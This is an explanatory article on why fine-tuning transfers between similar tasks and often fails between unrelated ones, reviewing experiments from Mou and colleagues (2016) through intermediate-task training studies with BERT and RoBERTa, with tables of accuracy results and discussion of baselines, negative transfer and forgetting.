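# Why fine-tuning transfers between similar tasks and often fails between unrelated ones

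## What do transfer and negative transfer mean, and how are they measured?

Transfer learning is the reuse of what a model learned on one task, called the source, to improve its performance on another, called the target. Transfer is positive when training on the source improves performance on the target, null when it makes no difference, and negative when it makes performance worse. In current AI, transfer usually involves fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained neural network on new data. Fine-tuning usually improves performance on tasks similar to the one in the new data, but on very different tasks it often has no effect and sometimes makes performance worse. Estimates of how common each outcome is differ, partly because researchers use the word "transfer" for different experiments and compare their results with different baselines.

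### How a model is trained

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the opposite way.

A language model gets most of its ability from pretraining, in which it learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on far less data. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to label film reviews as positive or negative, then wants to use it to label reviews from another collection or to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a place, a time or a number. *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?* (Mou, Meng and colleagues, 2016), an early controlled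 study of language processing, used these tasks.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer gives the model a review with the right answer, "positive", and training makes that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Either method can train all the weights or only a few. LoRA saves memory and compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training small matrices whose product is added to them. For a weight matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, LoRA might train one matrix of 1,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 1,000, which is 32,000 numbers instead of a million.

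### Three experiments with one name

In the first kind of experiment, the model trains on the source and then on the target. For example, it trains on film reviews, then on a few thousand labelled questions, and is then tested on questions. When the starting point is a pretrained model, researchers call this intermediate-task training. Mou and colleagues also ran a stricter version, in which they froze most of the network after training on film reviews. A network's features are the quantities it computes internally from the input, and its readout maps those features to an output. With the features frozen, only a new readout can learn from the questions, so the score is a fairly direct test of whether features learned from film reviews help sort questions.

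The second kind skips training on the target. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) used nine language models and four benchmarks, each in eleven languages. They fine-tuned each model on one benchmark in one language, then tested it on every other combination of benchmark and language. This works because a language model can attempt any task expressed in words. An older classifier with two outputs, "positive" and "negative", cannot answer a question with six possible labels. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) deals with the same obstacle in networks that learn new classes one group after another. These networks have no outputs for classes they haven't seen, so direct tests on those classes show about zero transfer, and the experimenters probe the features instead.

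The third design trains on both tasks at once. Mou and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the two losses, λ times the target loss plus (1 − λ) times the source loss. In practice, they drew each training example from the target task with probability λ and from the source task otherwise. With several source tasks, the training set becomes a mixture, and some experiments combine this with the second design by leaving the target task out of the mixture.

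Experiments that train on the target task after the source task can hide harm from the source. If training on film reviews moves the weights in a direction that is bad for questions, later training on questions can move them back, and the final score may not reflect the damage. Without that later training, the score reflects all of it. Two experiments can therefore disagree about whether a source is harmful without contradicting each other, if only one of them includes later training on the target task.

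### Choosing a baseline

Transfer is always the difference between a score and a baseline score, and researchers choose the baseline. The following accuracies on question sorting are invented.

| Model | Accuracy on questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no fine-tuning | 55 |
| New network with random weights, trained on questions | 84 |
| Pretrained model, fine-tuned on questions | 92 |
| Pretrained model, fine-tuned on film reviews, then on questions | 90 |
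| Pretrained model, fine-tuned on film reviews only | 50 |

The model fine-tuned on film reviews and then on questions scores 6 points higher than the new network, 35 points higher than the untuned pretrained model, and 2 points lower than the model fine-tuned on questions alone. Only the last comparison isolates the effect of the film reviews. The 6-point gain may come entirely from pretraining, and most of the 35-point gain comes from the labelled questions.

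Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, turned this reasoning into a definition. Write A for a training method, S for the source data, T for the target data and R for the expected error on the target. Negative transfer occurs when

R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T)),

that is, when the same method makes more errors with the source data than without them. The method has to stay the same on both sides. Comparing a LoRA run that includes film reviews with the best result anyone has achieved on questions would mix up the effect of the reviews with the effect of LoRA.

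When there is no training on the target task, the same logic makes the untuned model the natural baseline. By that measure, the model fine-tuned only on film reviews has lost 5 points. Wang and colleagues thought negative transfer unlikely without labelled target data, because the baseline would then be a model that does little better than guess. But a pretrained model can do better than that before any fine-tuning, as this one did with its starting score of 55, so fine-tuning can make it worse.

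The untuned model is still an awkward baseline. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) reports that its score depends on the format of the prompt and on how the grader extracts the answer. If an untuned model replies "this asks for a place" where the grader expects "location", fine-tuning on almost anything with short answers might raise its score without teaching it to sort questions. In the paper's experiments, sources that shared a reasoning approach with the target beat sources that shared its topic in all five models. That comparison alone doesn't show whether either kind of source helped or harmed relative to the untuned model. Both kinds improved on it in four of the models, but in the fifth, Qwen, the topic-matched sources lowered the score by an average of 6.3 points, while the approach-matched ones raised it by 9.9.

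Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, use another baseline, the average source. They fine-tune on mixtures of exactly 6,000 examples, so adding one task type means fewer examples of the others, and they estimate the effect of replacing an average source with a particular one. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using multi-hop questions (which require combining several facts) as a source lowers accuracy on definitions by 1.24 points relative to an average source. Adding them to a mixture of the same total size lowers it by 1.92 points. Both effects are negative here, but their signs can differ because a source can be worse than average and still improve accuracy.

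### No benefit, harm and forgetting

A small fall in a score is not enough to show negative transfer. Mou and colleagues trained their question sorter five times without transfer, from different random starting weights, and got an average accuracy of 90.8% with a standard deviation of 0.9. When they trained it on film reviews first, it scored 90.4%. The difference is two questions in a test set of 500 and is best read as null transfer. Dymkiewicz and colleagues average over three runs and count a fall as harmful only if it is at least one percentage point, but they count any rise as positive. Their rates of positive and harmful transfer are therefore not directly comparable.

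Null and negative transfer also have different explanations. If two tasks share nothing that the network could reuse, training on one should not help with the other. Training on one can harm performance on the other only if both use the same parts of the network but require those parts to compute different things.

Forgetting is the loss of an ability that the model had before it was fine-tuned on something else. In the example, negative transfer would be training on film reviews making the model worse at questions, and forgetting would be training on questions making it worse at film reviews. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, use one scheme to measure how earlier tasks affect later ones and how later tasks affect earlier ones. They train a network on a series of tasks and test it on every task after each stage of training. R(i, j) is the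 accuracy on task j after training on task i.

- Backward transfer is the average of R(last, i) − R(i, i) over the earlier tasks, which compares the final accuracy on each with the accuracy right after learning it. If accuracy on film reviews is 95% after the reviews and 87% after the questions, backward transfer is −8 points. A large negative value is forgetting.
- Forward transfer is the average of R(i − 1, i) − b(i) over the later tasks, where b(i) is the accuracy of a network with random weights. It measures how well the network does on a task just before training on it.

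The baseline matters here too. A network with random weights would sort about 17% of questions correctly if it guessed evenly among six kinds. The film-review model in the table scores 50%, so this formula gives it a forward transfer of +33 points, even though it scores 5 points lower than the pretrained model it came from. Researchers also measure forgetting in more than one way. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* reports it as the drop from the network's best accuracy on a task to its final accuracy. If accuracy on film reviews starts at 80%, rises to 85% during later training and ends at 82%, backward transfer is +2 points and forgetting is 3 points.

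With pretrained models, negative transfer and forgetting overlap. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes 24 pairs of very different tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation. Fine-tuning on the first task generally made the model worse at the second than the pretrained model had been. This is negative transfer if the pretrained model is the baseline, but the model has also forgotten something it learned in pretraining. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) defines negative transfer more broadly, as a decline after fine-tuning on either the target task or general benchmarks. This includes a model that gets worse at the task it was fine-tuned on, where there may be no separate source task. A claim of negative transfer is hard to interpret without a stated baseline. Spillover is a broader term for any change in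 behaviour on inputs that the fine-tuning was not meant to affect, including changes that don't show up in any accuracy score.

### What counts as similar

"Similar tasks" can mean similar in at least four ways: the task itself, the domain (the subject matter or kind of text), the language, and the answer format. Film reviews and restaurant reviews pose the same task, judging an opinion, in different domains. Film reviews and questions about films share a domain but pose different tasks. English and Spanish film reviews differ in language. The answer format differs when a model expresses the same judgement in one word or in a paragraph. These terms are used loosely, and Mou and colleagues, for example, call each dataset a domain.

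Most comparisons change several factors at once, such as task, language, domain and answer format. Dymkiewicz and colleagues use the same examples in all eleven languages, so they can change the task or the language alone. Siboni and Rostami hold the domain nearly constant by generating eight task types from one collection of neuroscience papers. Answer format is easier to overlook. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) reports that answer length in the source data affects what the fine-tuned model writes on other tasks, which can change its score whether or not the tasks share a skill.

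*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) gives a more formal list of the ways source and target can differ. These are differences in the possible inputs, the possible labels, how often each input occurs, and which label goes with a given input. The last kind creates a direct conflict. "Unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a car's brakes, so a network that has learned the first reading has to unlearn it for the second. The survey concentrates on cases where source and target have the same kinds of inputs and labels, as two sets of reviews do. Much of the older theory is about such changes of domain, so it applies less directly to the step from reviews to questions, where the labels change. Measures of how much two tasks overlap inside a network came later.

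### Where the ideas come from

Psychologists studied transfer long before there were neural networks. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had five people practise marking every word that contained both e and s. Before and after the practice, they tested the same people on finding other pairs of letters, misspelled words and single letters. Eight others took some of the tests twice without practising, which gave a baseline for how much people improved just by repeating a test. The practised skill carried over only in part. Accuracy improved most on words with s and p and words with e and r, pairs that each share a letter with the practised one. Thorndike and Woodworth attributed such gains to "identical elements" in the two activities and rejected the idea of a general power of observation that any practice would strengthen. They called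 their experiments rough and warned against reading much into individual records.

Zhang and colleagues date the first study of negative transfer in machine learning to 2005, but there is earlier work. In *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976*, Bozinovski (2020) reviews his experiments from 1976 to 1981 with a simple network that learned to recognise letters. The network needed two teaching presentations to learn A and B from a blank state, but eight if it had already learned E and F. Learning A, B and T first, however, cut the presentations needed for E, F and T from twelve to three. Learning E and F first only slowed the learning of A and B. The network still got both right in the end, so an experiment that compared only final accuracy would have recorded no transfer.

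In *To Transfer or Not To Transfer* (2005), Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues used a statistical classifier, not a neural network, to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation, with data from 21 people. For each target person, they trained the classifier on between 2 and 32 of that person's decisions, with or without another person's decisions. They then sorted the pairs of people by whether the extra data helped, hurt, or made no statistically significant difference. Data from similar people helped and data from dissimilar people often hurt, and both effects shrank as the researchers added more of the target person's decisions.

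Wang and colleagues later argued that more target data has two opposing effects. It improves the baseline, so a slightly different source is more likely to hurt by comparison, but it also helps a good method identify which parts of the source are worth using. The shrinking effects that Rosenstein and colleagues found cover only up to 32 examples, so they do not show which of the two is stronger with thousands.

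## What did the first controlled experiments in language processing find?

By 2016, image researchers routinely reused trained networks, but attempts to do the same with text had given inconsistent results. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) reported that training first on a much larger dataset for the same task raised accuracy on a small one from 71.3% to 80.8%. Other attempts had gained a fraction of a point. Mou and colleagues (November 2016) kept the network and the source task fixed and changed only the target task. Training on the source first raised accuracy by about six points when the target had the same meaning as the source, but made almost no difference when the two were unrelated.

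### Six datasets and two small networks

The experiments came in two groups, each with one large source dataset and two small target datasets. In one group, the network classified single texts. The source was 550,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. One target was 8,500 short texts from another collection of film reviews, with the same two labels, and the other was 4,800 questions to sort into six kinds.

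The other group used pairs of sentences. Its source, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has about 550,000 training pairs. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If two dogs are running through a field, it follows that there are animals outdoors, but not that the dogs are chasing a stick. One target, SICK, has the same three labels and about 4,400 training pairs. The other target is a paraphrase corpus with about 3,600 training pairs from news articles, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

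The experiments used the same kind of network for all three datasets in a group, so that weights trained on one dataset could be transferred to another. The network for single texts was an LSTM, which reads one word at a time, updates a running summary and predicts the label from the summary after the last word. The network for pairs of texts was a convolutional network, which computes features from every window of five words and keeps the largest value of each feature.

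Both networks have three parts. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of 100 numbers, hidden layers combine these into features of the whole text, and the output layer is the readout. The baseline networks started with embeddings from word2vec, a program that learns them from unlabelled text, so any gain from copying the source network's embeddings is in addition to any gain from word2vec.

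Mou and colleagues copied one, two or all three parts of the source network to the target network. They either froze the copied parts or retrained them on the target task along with the rest. The table gives percent accuracy on the target task. Some entries are blank because they couldn't copy the output layer between tasks with different labels.

| Parts copied from the source | Film reviews to film reviews | Film reviews to questions | Inference to inference | Inference to paraphrase |
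|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 75.1 | 90.8 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Embeddings, frozen | 78.2 | 93.2 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Embeddings and hidden layers, frozen | 78.8 | 55.6 | 70.0 | 66.4 |
| All three, frozen | 73.6 | – | 43.1 | – |
| Embeddings, retrained | 78.3 | 92.6 | 71.0 | 69.9 |
| Embeddings and hidden layers, retrained | 81.4 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 68.8 |
| All three, retrained | 80.9 | – | 77.6 | – |
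| Always guessing the commonest label | 50.0 | 22.9 | 56.9 | 66.5 |

### Null transfer, with harm only in frozen networks

Copying the embeddings and hidden layers and then retraining them on the target task raised accuracy from 75.1% to 81.4% when transferring from one set of film reviews to another, and from 70.9% to 76.3% when transferring between two inference datasets. On the unrelated targets, accuracy fell by 0.4 points for question sorting and 0.2 for paraphrase detection. Both drops were well within the spread of the baseline runs, so transfer had no detectable effect on these tasks, though the retraining may have hidden some harm from it.

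With the copied layers frozen, the score on question sorting fell to 55.6%, and the score on paraphrase detection fell to about what always guessing the most common label would get. The new readouts did no better on their own training examples, scoring 48.2% on questions and 65.5% on paraphrases, so overfitting can't explain the low scores. The copied features didn't contain the information the readouts needed, at least not in a form they could use.

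Joint training, which mixes source and target examples, led to the same conclusion. It helped on both related targets but on neither unrelated one, whatever the proportions. At its best, it did slightly worse than copying and retraining on film reviews and slightly better on inference. Combining the two methods brought no further gain.

### Which layers carried over

Two datasets with the same task and labels can still need different output layers. With every layer frozen, the film-review network scored 73.6% on the other reviews, close to the baseline, but the inference network scored only 43.1% on SICK, well below the 56.9% from always guessing the most common label. A new output layer on the same frozen features raised the SICK score to 70.0%. Bowman and colleagues had seen the same failure a year earlier in a network trained only on SNLI, which scored 46.7% on SICK. It labelled more of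 the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, which they thought might be because the two datasets' creators had presented the labelling task in subtly different ways.

Transferring hidden layers helped only between tasks with the same meaning. Adding them to the retrained embeddings raised accuracy by 3.1 points on film reviews and 5.3 on SICK. Mou and colleagues suggest that individual words convey much of a review's sentiment, which embeddings can capture, while inference depends more on how words combine.

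Only the embeddings helped when transferred to an unrelated task. Embeddings trained on film reviews improved question classification by about two points, whether they were frozen or retrained. The evidence from sentence pairs is weaker, because embeddings trained on SNLI raised paraphrase detection by 0.9 points when retrained but lowered it by the same amount when frozen.

The overall null effect may be a small gain from copying the embeddings, cancelled out by a small loss from copying the hidden layers. On questions, the network scored 92.6% with only the embeddings copied and 90.4% with the hidden layers copied too. On paraphrases, also copying the hidden layers lowered the score by 1.1 points. Both drops are more than twice the standard deviation of the baseline runs. However, they amount to only about 11 questions and 19 sentence pairs, and each source network came from a single training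 run.

### Are the features of an unrelated task worse than random ones?

Judging whether the 55.6% score from frozen features shows harm would require comparing it with the score of a frozen network with random weights, which Mou and colleagues did not report. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017) includes this baseline. In its experiments, a much wider LSTM turned each sentence into 4,096 numbers, and only a simple classifier on top of them learned the target task.

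On question sorting, the network with random weights scored 85.8%. Training it on film sentiment first gave 86.0%, so this was again null transfer, without the earlier collapse to 55.6%. The wider network could probably keep information about a sentence that its source task didn't need, whereas the narrower network's 100 numbers left little room for it. The two networks also differ in other ways, so width may not be the whole explanation.

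After training on inference, the wide network scored 75.1% on paraphrase detection, compared with 73.2% when it started from random weights. Mou and colleagues had found no benefit from transferring inference to paraphrase detection, so their result doesn't hold for every network. Training on inference could also help a little with question sorting, a very different task, on which the network scored 88.7%.

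The high scores of untrained networks also show how much the word embeddings contribute to performance. *No Training Required* (2019) multiplied pretrained word embeddings by a random matrix, pooled the results, and trained only the final classifier. This method scored 88.8% on question sorting. Across ten tasks, the best of three such random methods came within 1.7 points, on average, of a comparable network trained on inference.

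### Rereading an earlier success

A well-known success looked like evidence against these findings. Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, trained one system on several tasks at once to improve semantic role labelling, the task of marking who did what to whom in a sentence. The other tasks were tagging parts of speech, splitting sentences into phrases, recognising names, and a language model that learned from Wikipedia to tell real stretches of text from altered ones. The system's error rate fell by 1.91 to 3.90 points, depending on the size of the word embeddings.

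Mou and colleagues went back to the detailed results and found that most of the gain came from the word embeddings that the language model had supplied. The original figures bear them out:

| Tasks trained with semantic role labelling | Error (%), 15 numbers per word | Error (%), 50 numbers per word | Error (%), 100 numbers per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.54 | 17.33 | 18.40 |
| Three labelled tasks | 16.33 | 16.36 | 16.27 |
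| Language model | 14.42 | 14.30 | 14.46 |
| Language model and three labelled tasks | 14.63 | 14.44 | 14.50 |

With the language model included, the three labelled tasks raised the error by 0.04 to 0.21 points, though Mou and colleagues describe these changes as small improvements in accuracy. The differences are tiny, but they strengthen the case that the labelled tasks added nothing. Without the language model, the same tasks lowered the error by 0.21 to 2.13 points, so they seem to have helped mainly as a poorer source of word embeddings than the language model.

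In their 2008 system, Collobert and Weston shared only the embeddings between tasks and gave each task its own higher layers, so we can't tell from it whether hidden layers transfer.

### The early checkpoints that transferred best

Mou and colleagues copied weights from the source network at different stages of its training to find out when they transferred best. With film reviews, accuracy on the target task rose and levelled off along with accuracy on the source task. With inference, the weights transferred best after only two passes through SNLI. The network's accuracy on SNLI was then 72.65%, and retraining it on SICK gave 78.98%. When the weights were copied later, accuracy on SICK gradually fell by about 2.7 points, even though accuracy on SNLI kept rising and later reached 76.26%. Mou and colleagues described the two results as inconsistent and unexplained.

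They had considered that a network might become too specialised in its source. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) offers some support from small image tasks. Late in training, a classifier's features for all the training examples of one class tend to shrink towards a single point, which erases differences within the class. Checkpoints where this had gone further transferred worse. Specialisation might also explain why film reviews showed no decline. The film-review network did well on the other reviews without any retraining, so the source and target labels must have matched closely, and specialising in one would do little harm on the other. SNLI and SICK matched badly, so specialising in one might do more harm on the other. This explanation is a guess, which the 2016 experiments did not test.

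Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) later found a similar effect in far larger models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, they fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) performed better before fine-tuning, but afterwards it scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. In smaller models, they found that longer pretraining made performance more sensitive to any change in the weights, even random noise. They did not see the decline in OLMo models with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. It is unknown whether the decline in OLMo-1B has the same cause as the decline on SICK.

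### Is text different from images?

Mou and colleagues contrasted their finding with image recognition, where they thought even high-level features almost always transferred. Their main comparison was with *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014), which used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Yosinski and colleagues divided the classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first one to seven layers of one network, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained the resulting network on the other half.

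A random split makes the halves similar because cats, for example, end up in both. For a dissimilar pair, Yosinski and colleagues put 551 classes of mostly man-made things in one half and 449 classes of natural things in the other. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly between similar halves, even when frozen. Freezing all seven copied layers reduced accuracy by 8 percentage points between similar halves and 25 between dissimilar ones. Features from the dissimilar half still worked far better than random ones. With three or more random layers, the network's accuracy fell close to chance.

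Part of the drop in accuracy did not come from differences between the tasks. As a control, they copied and froze layers from a network trained on the same half of the classes, so the features suited the task exactly. Accuracy still fell when they cut the network in the middle, especially after layer four or five, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other and new upper layers could not recover that fit. Near the output this effect almost disappeared, and most of the drop came from features specific to the source task. Mou and colleagues cut their networks just before the output layer, so this effect probably doesn't explain their 55.6%.

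When the copied layers were also trained on the target, transfer between similar halves raised accuracy by 1.6 points on average over a network trained only on the target, and by 2.1 points when at least five layers were copied. A control with the same amount of training did not improve, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. Yosinski and colleagues report results with retraining only for similar halves, so they don't show whether retraining would have recovered the 25 points.

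Mou and colleagues suggested that the contrast came from the input. Pixels are raw signals, so any network that processes photographs needs detectors for edges and patches of colour. Words already carry meaning, so a text network may specialise in its first layers. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence only partly supports it. The first layer, the embeddings, still helped with questions after training on film reviews, and transfer problems began at the hidden layers. Those layers sat directly below the output, where the image networks had also lost the most. Both kinds of network had general early layers and task-specific late ones, but the text networks had very few layers in between.

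The distances between tasks aren't comparable either. Classifying man-made objects and classifying animals both involve naming what a photograph shows, whereas going from classifying film reviews to classifying questions by type changes the kind of judgement as well as the subject.

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested transfer between less similar image tasks, from ImageNet to medical images. They scored the networks by AUC, on which guessing gets 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. For detecting a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, pretraining on ImageNet raised the score of a large standard network from 96.4% to 96.7% and changed the scores of four smaller ones by at most 0.1 points. Results on chest X-rays were mixed. With only 5,000 retinal images to train on, the large network gained 2.4 points from pretraining, but two smaller ones gained 0.3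 or less. Raghu and colleagues found that the networks reused ImageNet features mostly in the lowest two layers. Transfer between distant image tasks can therefore be close to zero too, even though the tasks share edge detectors, and the difference between text and images is smaller than it seemed in 2016.

How general each layer of a network is also depends on its training data. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) reports that models pretrained on larger and more varied data spread useful information more evenly across their layers, while narrower training concentrates it near the output. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tests several families of language models on 32 tasks and finds that features from the middle layers consistently outperform those from the final layer.

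### What the design could not separate

Each related pair in the 2016 study shared a domain as well as a task. Both sets of reviews were about films. SNLI took its starting sentences from captions of photographs, and, as *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2023) describes, SICK's sentences came from descriptions of photographs and videos. The unrelated targets (questions and news sentences) differed from their sources in both task and domain, so the experiments can't show whether the similarity in task or in domain mattered.

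Semwal, Mathur and colleagues (2018), in *A Practitioners' Guide to Transfer Learning for Text Classification*, came closer to separating the effect of a shared task from that of a shared subject. With the same small film-review dataset as the target, transfer from Amazon product reviews scored 84.1%, against 83.3% from other film reviews. That suggests a shared task can matter more than a shared subject, but the Amazon set was also much larger, with 3 million reviews against 25,000, and covered far more of the target's vocabulary.

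Transfer sometimes failed even when the task was the same. Bowman and colleagues also tried to transfer their SNLI-trained network to RTE-3, another inference dataset, but none of the training methods they tried gave competitive results. They blamed the unfamiliar kind of text and the small training set of 800 examples.

The size of the gains also depended on the baseline. Semwal and colleagues used a convolutional network that scored 81.8% on the film reviews without transfer, slightly more than Mou and colleagues' 2016 LSTM had reached with transfer. The best source added only 2.3 points to the convolutional network's score, compared with 6.3 for the LSTM. This comparison is rough because the two teams tested on different splits of the data.

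Mou and colleagues acknowledged that other models, tasks and datasets might give different results. They based their conclusion that similarity of meaning determines whether transfer works on four pairs of tasks and on small networks with 100 units per layer. Only the word embeddings in these networks had been pretrained on unlabelled text. Within a few years, most researchers were starting from large models with every layer pretrained.

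## Did large pretrained models remove the dependence on similarity?

Large pretrained models weakened the dependence on similarity but did not remove it. From 2018, researchers increasingly started from models with every layer already trained on large collections of text. With these models, source tasks that looked nothing like the target sometimes helped, and when there was plenty of target data, most source tasks made little difference either way. Similar source tasks still tended to help more, and training on an unsuitable one could now damage abilities the model had gained in pretraining.

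Most experiments on this question date from 2018 to 2021. They used models that are tiny by current standards and that choose labels or mark passages instead of writing text, so their numbers are a poor guide to current models. They are still useful because they cover more than a thousand pairs of tasks and led to several competing explanations of transfer.

### What pretraining changed

In Mou and colleagues' 2016 experiments, only the source task trained the hidden layers before training on the target task began. A pretrained model already has general features. BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned mainly by filling in words hidden from sentences in books and Wikipedia. To fill the gap in "the film was so ___ that we left early", a model needs some grasp of grammar, meaning and even opinion. Fine-tuning on a source task can add to these features, leave them unchanged or damage them.

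In *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, Wang, Hula and colleagues compared 19 pretraining tasks. Their results favoured word prediction, especially when combined with further training on labelled tasks, but were mixed across the pretraining tasks.

Some transfers that had failed with small networks worked with pretrained models. Mou and colleagues had found that training on the inference dataset SNLI did not improve paraphrase detection. In *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) tested the same transfer on the same paraphrase corpus with three pretrained models. Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 86.0% with GPT, an early OpenAI model, and from 69.9% to 74.0% with an older model called ELMo. With BERT, which had the highest starting score, it fell from 89.0% to 88.5%.

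The other failure was Bowman and colleagues' attempt to transfer from SNLI to RTE-3, a small inference dataset. The later RTE dataset combines RTE-3 with others from the same series. Training BERT on SNLI before fine-tuning it on RTE raised its RTE accuracy from 70.0% to 80.1%.

### One source task, opposite results

Phang and colleagues used intermediate-task training, in which they fine-tuned a pretrained model on a source task with plenty of labelled data, then on the target task with a new output layer. They trained all the weights in both stages and compared the result with a baseline that skipped the source task.

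Two of the four source tasks were inference datasets, SNLI and the more varied MNLI, which has 393,000 training pairs drawn from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other kinds of text. In the third, QQP, the model had to judge whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. The fourth used 600,000 sentences from books, half of which had two to four pairs of words swapped, and the model had to detect the altered ones. The targets were the nine tasks of GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding.

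Transfer worked best between the two most similar tasks, MNLI and RTE. Training on MNLI raised BERT's accuracy on RTE from 70.0% to 83.4%, while training on QQP raised it to 74.7% and training to detect altered sentences lowered it to 59.6%. On a separate test set, the best source task gave a gain of ten points. All four source tasks made BERT worse at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, lowering its score from 62.1 to between 52.4 and 59.8.

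Training models to detect altered sentences had opposite effects on BERT and GPT. The table shows percent accuracy on MNLI, the target task, for different amounts of MNLI training data.

| MNLI training examples | BERT | BERT, altered sentences first | GPT | GPT, altered sentences first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69.7 | 35.3 | 55.7 | 74.6 |
| 5,000 | 77.1 | 59.1 | 68.8 | 77.5 |
| 393,000 | 86.2 | 84.5 | 81.2 | 81.0 |

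With 1,000 examples, BERT did barely better than guessing among three labels after training on the source task, even in the best of 20 runs. The same source task raised GPT's accuracy by 19 points. Similarity between the two tasks can't explain this difference, because the tasks were the same for both models.

Phang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how each model supplies features to its classifier. BERT's pretraining included a small classification task, which trained the features at one fixed position to summarise the text. GPT's pretraining did not, so training on any classification task, even an unrelated one, could prepare it for another. The pretraining data for both models already included these books, so GPT's gain probably did not come from new text. The suggestion does not explain why BERT lost so much.

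The table also clearly shows how later training can hide harm. BERT lost 34 points with 1,000 target examples, 18 with 5,000 and less than 2 with the full set. An experiment that used only the full set would have found only a minor loss.

### Gains, losses and forgetting

*Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues, 2020) tested every pairing of 11 source tasks and 10 target tasks three times. It used the large version of RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was pretrained more thoroughly, on over 160 gigabytes of text. It also fine-tuned each model on 25 probing tasks, which test narrow skills such as recognising the tense of a verb.

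Of the 110 pairs, 43 gained from the source, 62 lost, and 5 changed by less than 0.1 points. Three sources account for 28 of the losses, including almost all the large ones. Without those three, gains outnumber losses 41 to 34.

The next table lists the average change over the ten targets. The last column gives the change on one probing task, detecting whether someone has replaced a word in a sentence with a random word of the same kind.

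| Source task | Average change on targets (points) | Change in detecting a replaced word (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA: causes and effects in blog posts | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| HellaSwag: choosing how a scene continues | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA: everyday knowledge | +1.9 | +0.4 |
| MNLI: inference | +0.7 | −1.2 |
| SciTail: inference from science questions | +0.2 | −1.1 |
| SST-2: film reviews | −0.4 | −1.0 |
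| QA-SRL: questions about verbs | −1.3 | −1.8 |
| QAMR: questions about any word | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| QQP: matching questions | −7.1 | −2.5 |
| SocialIQA: social situations | −7.9 | −4.1 |
| CCG: a grammatical label for each word | −9.9 | −3.6 |

Apparent similarity predicted transfer poorly here. MNLI and RTE are both inference tasks, but MNLI raised the RTE score by only 3.1 points, compared with 5.1 for Cosmos QA and 4.8 for HellaSwag. SocialIQA is a multiple-choice test of common sense, like CommonsenseQA and Cosmos QA, yet it lowered the scores on those two by 7.8 and 9.1 points. Pruksachatkun and colleagues concluded that source tasks requiring complex reasoning work best, and found SocialIQA's failure surprising.

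They also noticed that the target tasks fared worst after training on the source tasks that most harmed certain probing tasks. In these probing tasks, the model must spot damage to a sentence, such as a replaced word, two swapped neighbours or clauses in the wrong order. They are the probing tasks most like RoBERTa's pretraining task of filling in hidden words. Pruksachatkun and colleagues therefore suspected that bad source tasks make the model forget some of what it learned in pretraining. The two columns of the table do fall nearly together.

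Forgetting could explain the losses but not the gains, since the three best sources hardly changed the model's ability to spot a replaced word. We would also expect the correlation if training on some sources made the model worse at everything.

There are signs that training sometimes failed. RoBERTa's average score on part-of-speech tagging fell from 98.1 to 0.7 when it was trained on QQP before being fine-tuned on tagging. An ordinary mismatch between tasks would not cause so large a drop. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, QQP did not hurt BERT on average and raised its RTE score by 4.7 points, whereas it lowered RoBERTa's by 2.4. Pruksachatkun and colleagues report that some runs never did better than chance, more often after QQP and SocialIQA, and their averages include these runs. The figures for the worst source tasks therefore reflect both unsuitable tasks and failed training.

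High starting scores limited the possible gains. On one small inference task, RoBERTa scored 99.1 without first being fine-tuned on a source task, and all eleven source tasks lowered that score. The target tasks that gained most had small training sets, while the amount of source data had no consistent effect.

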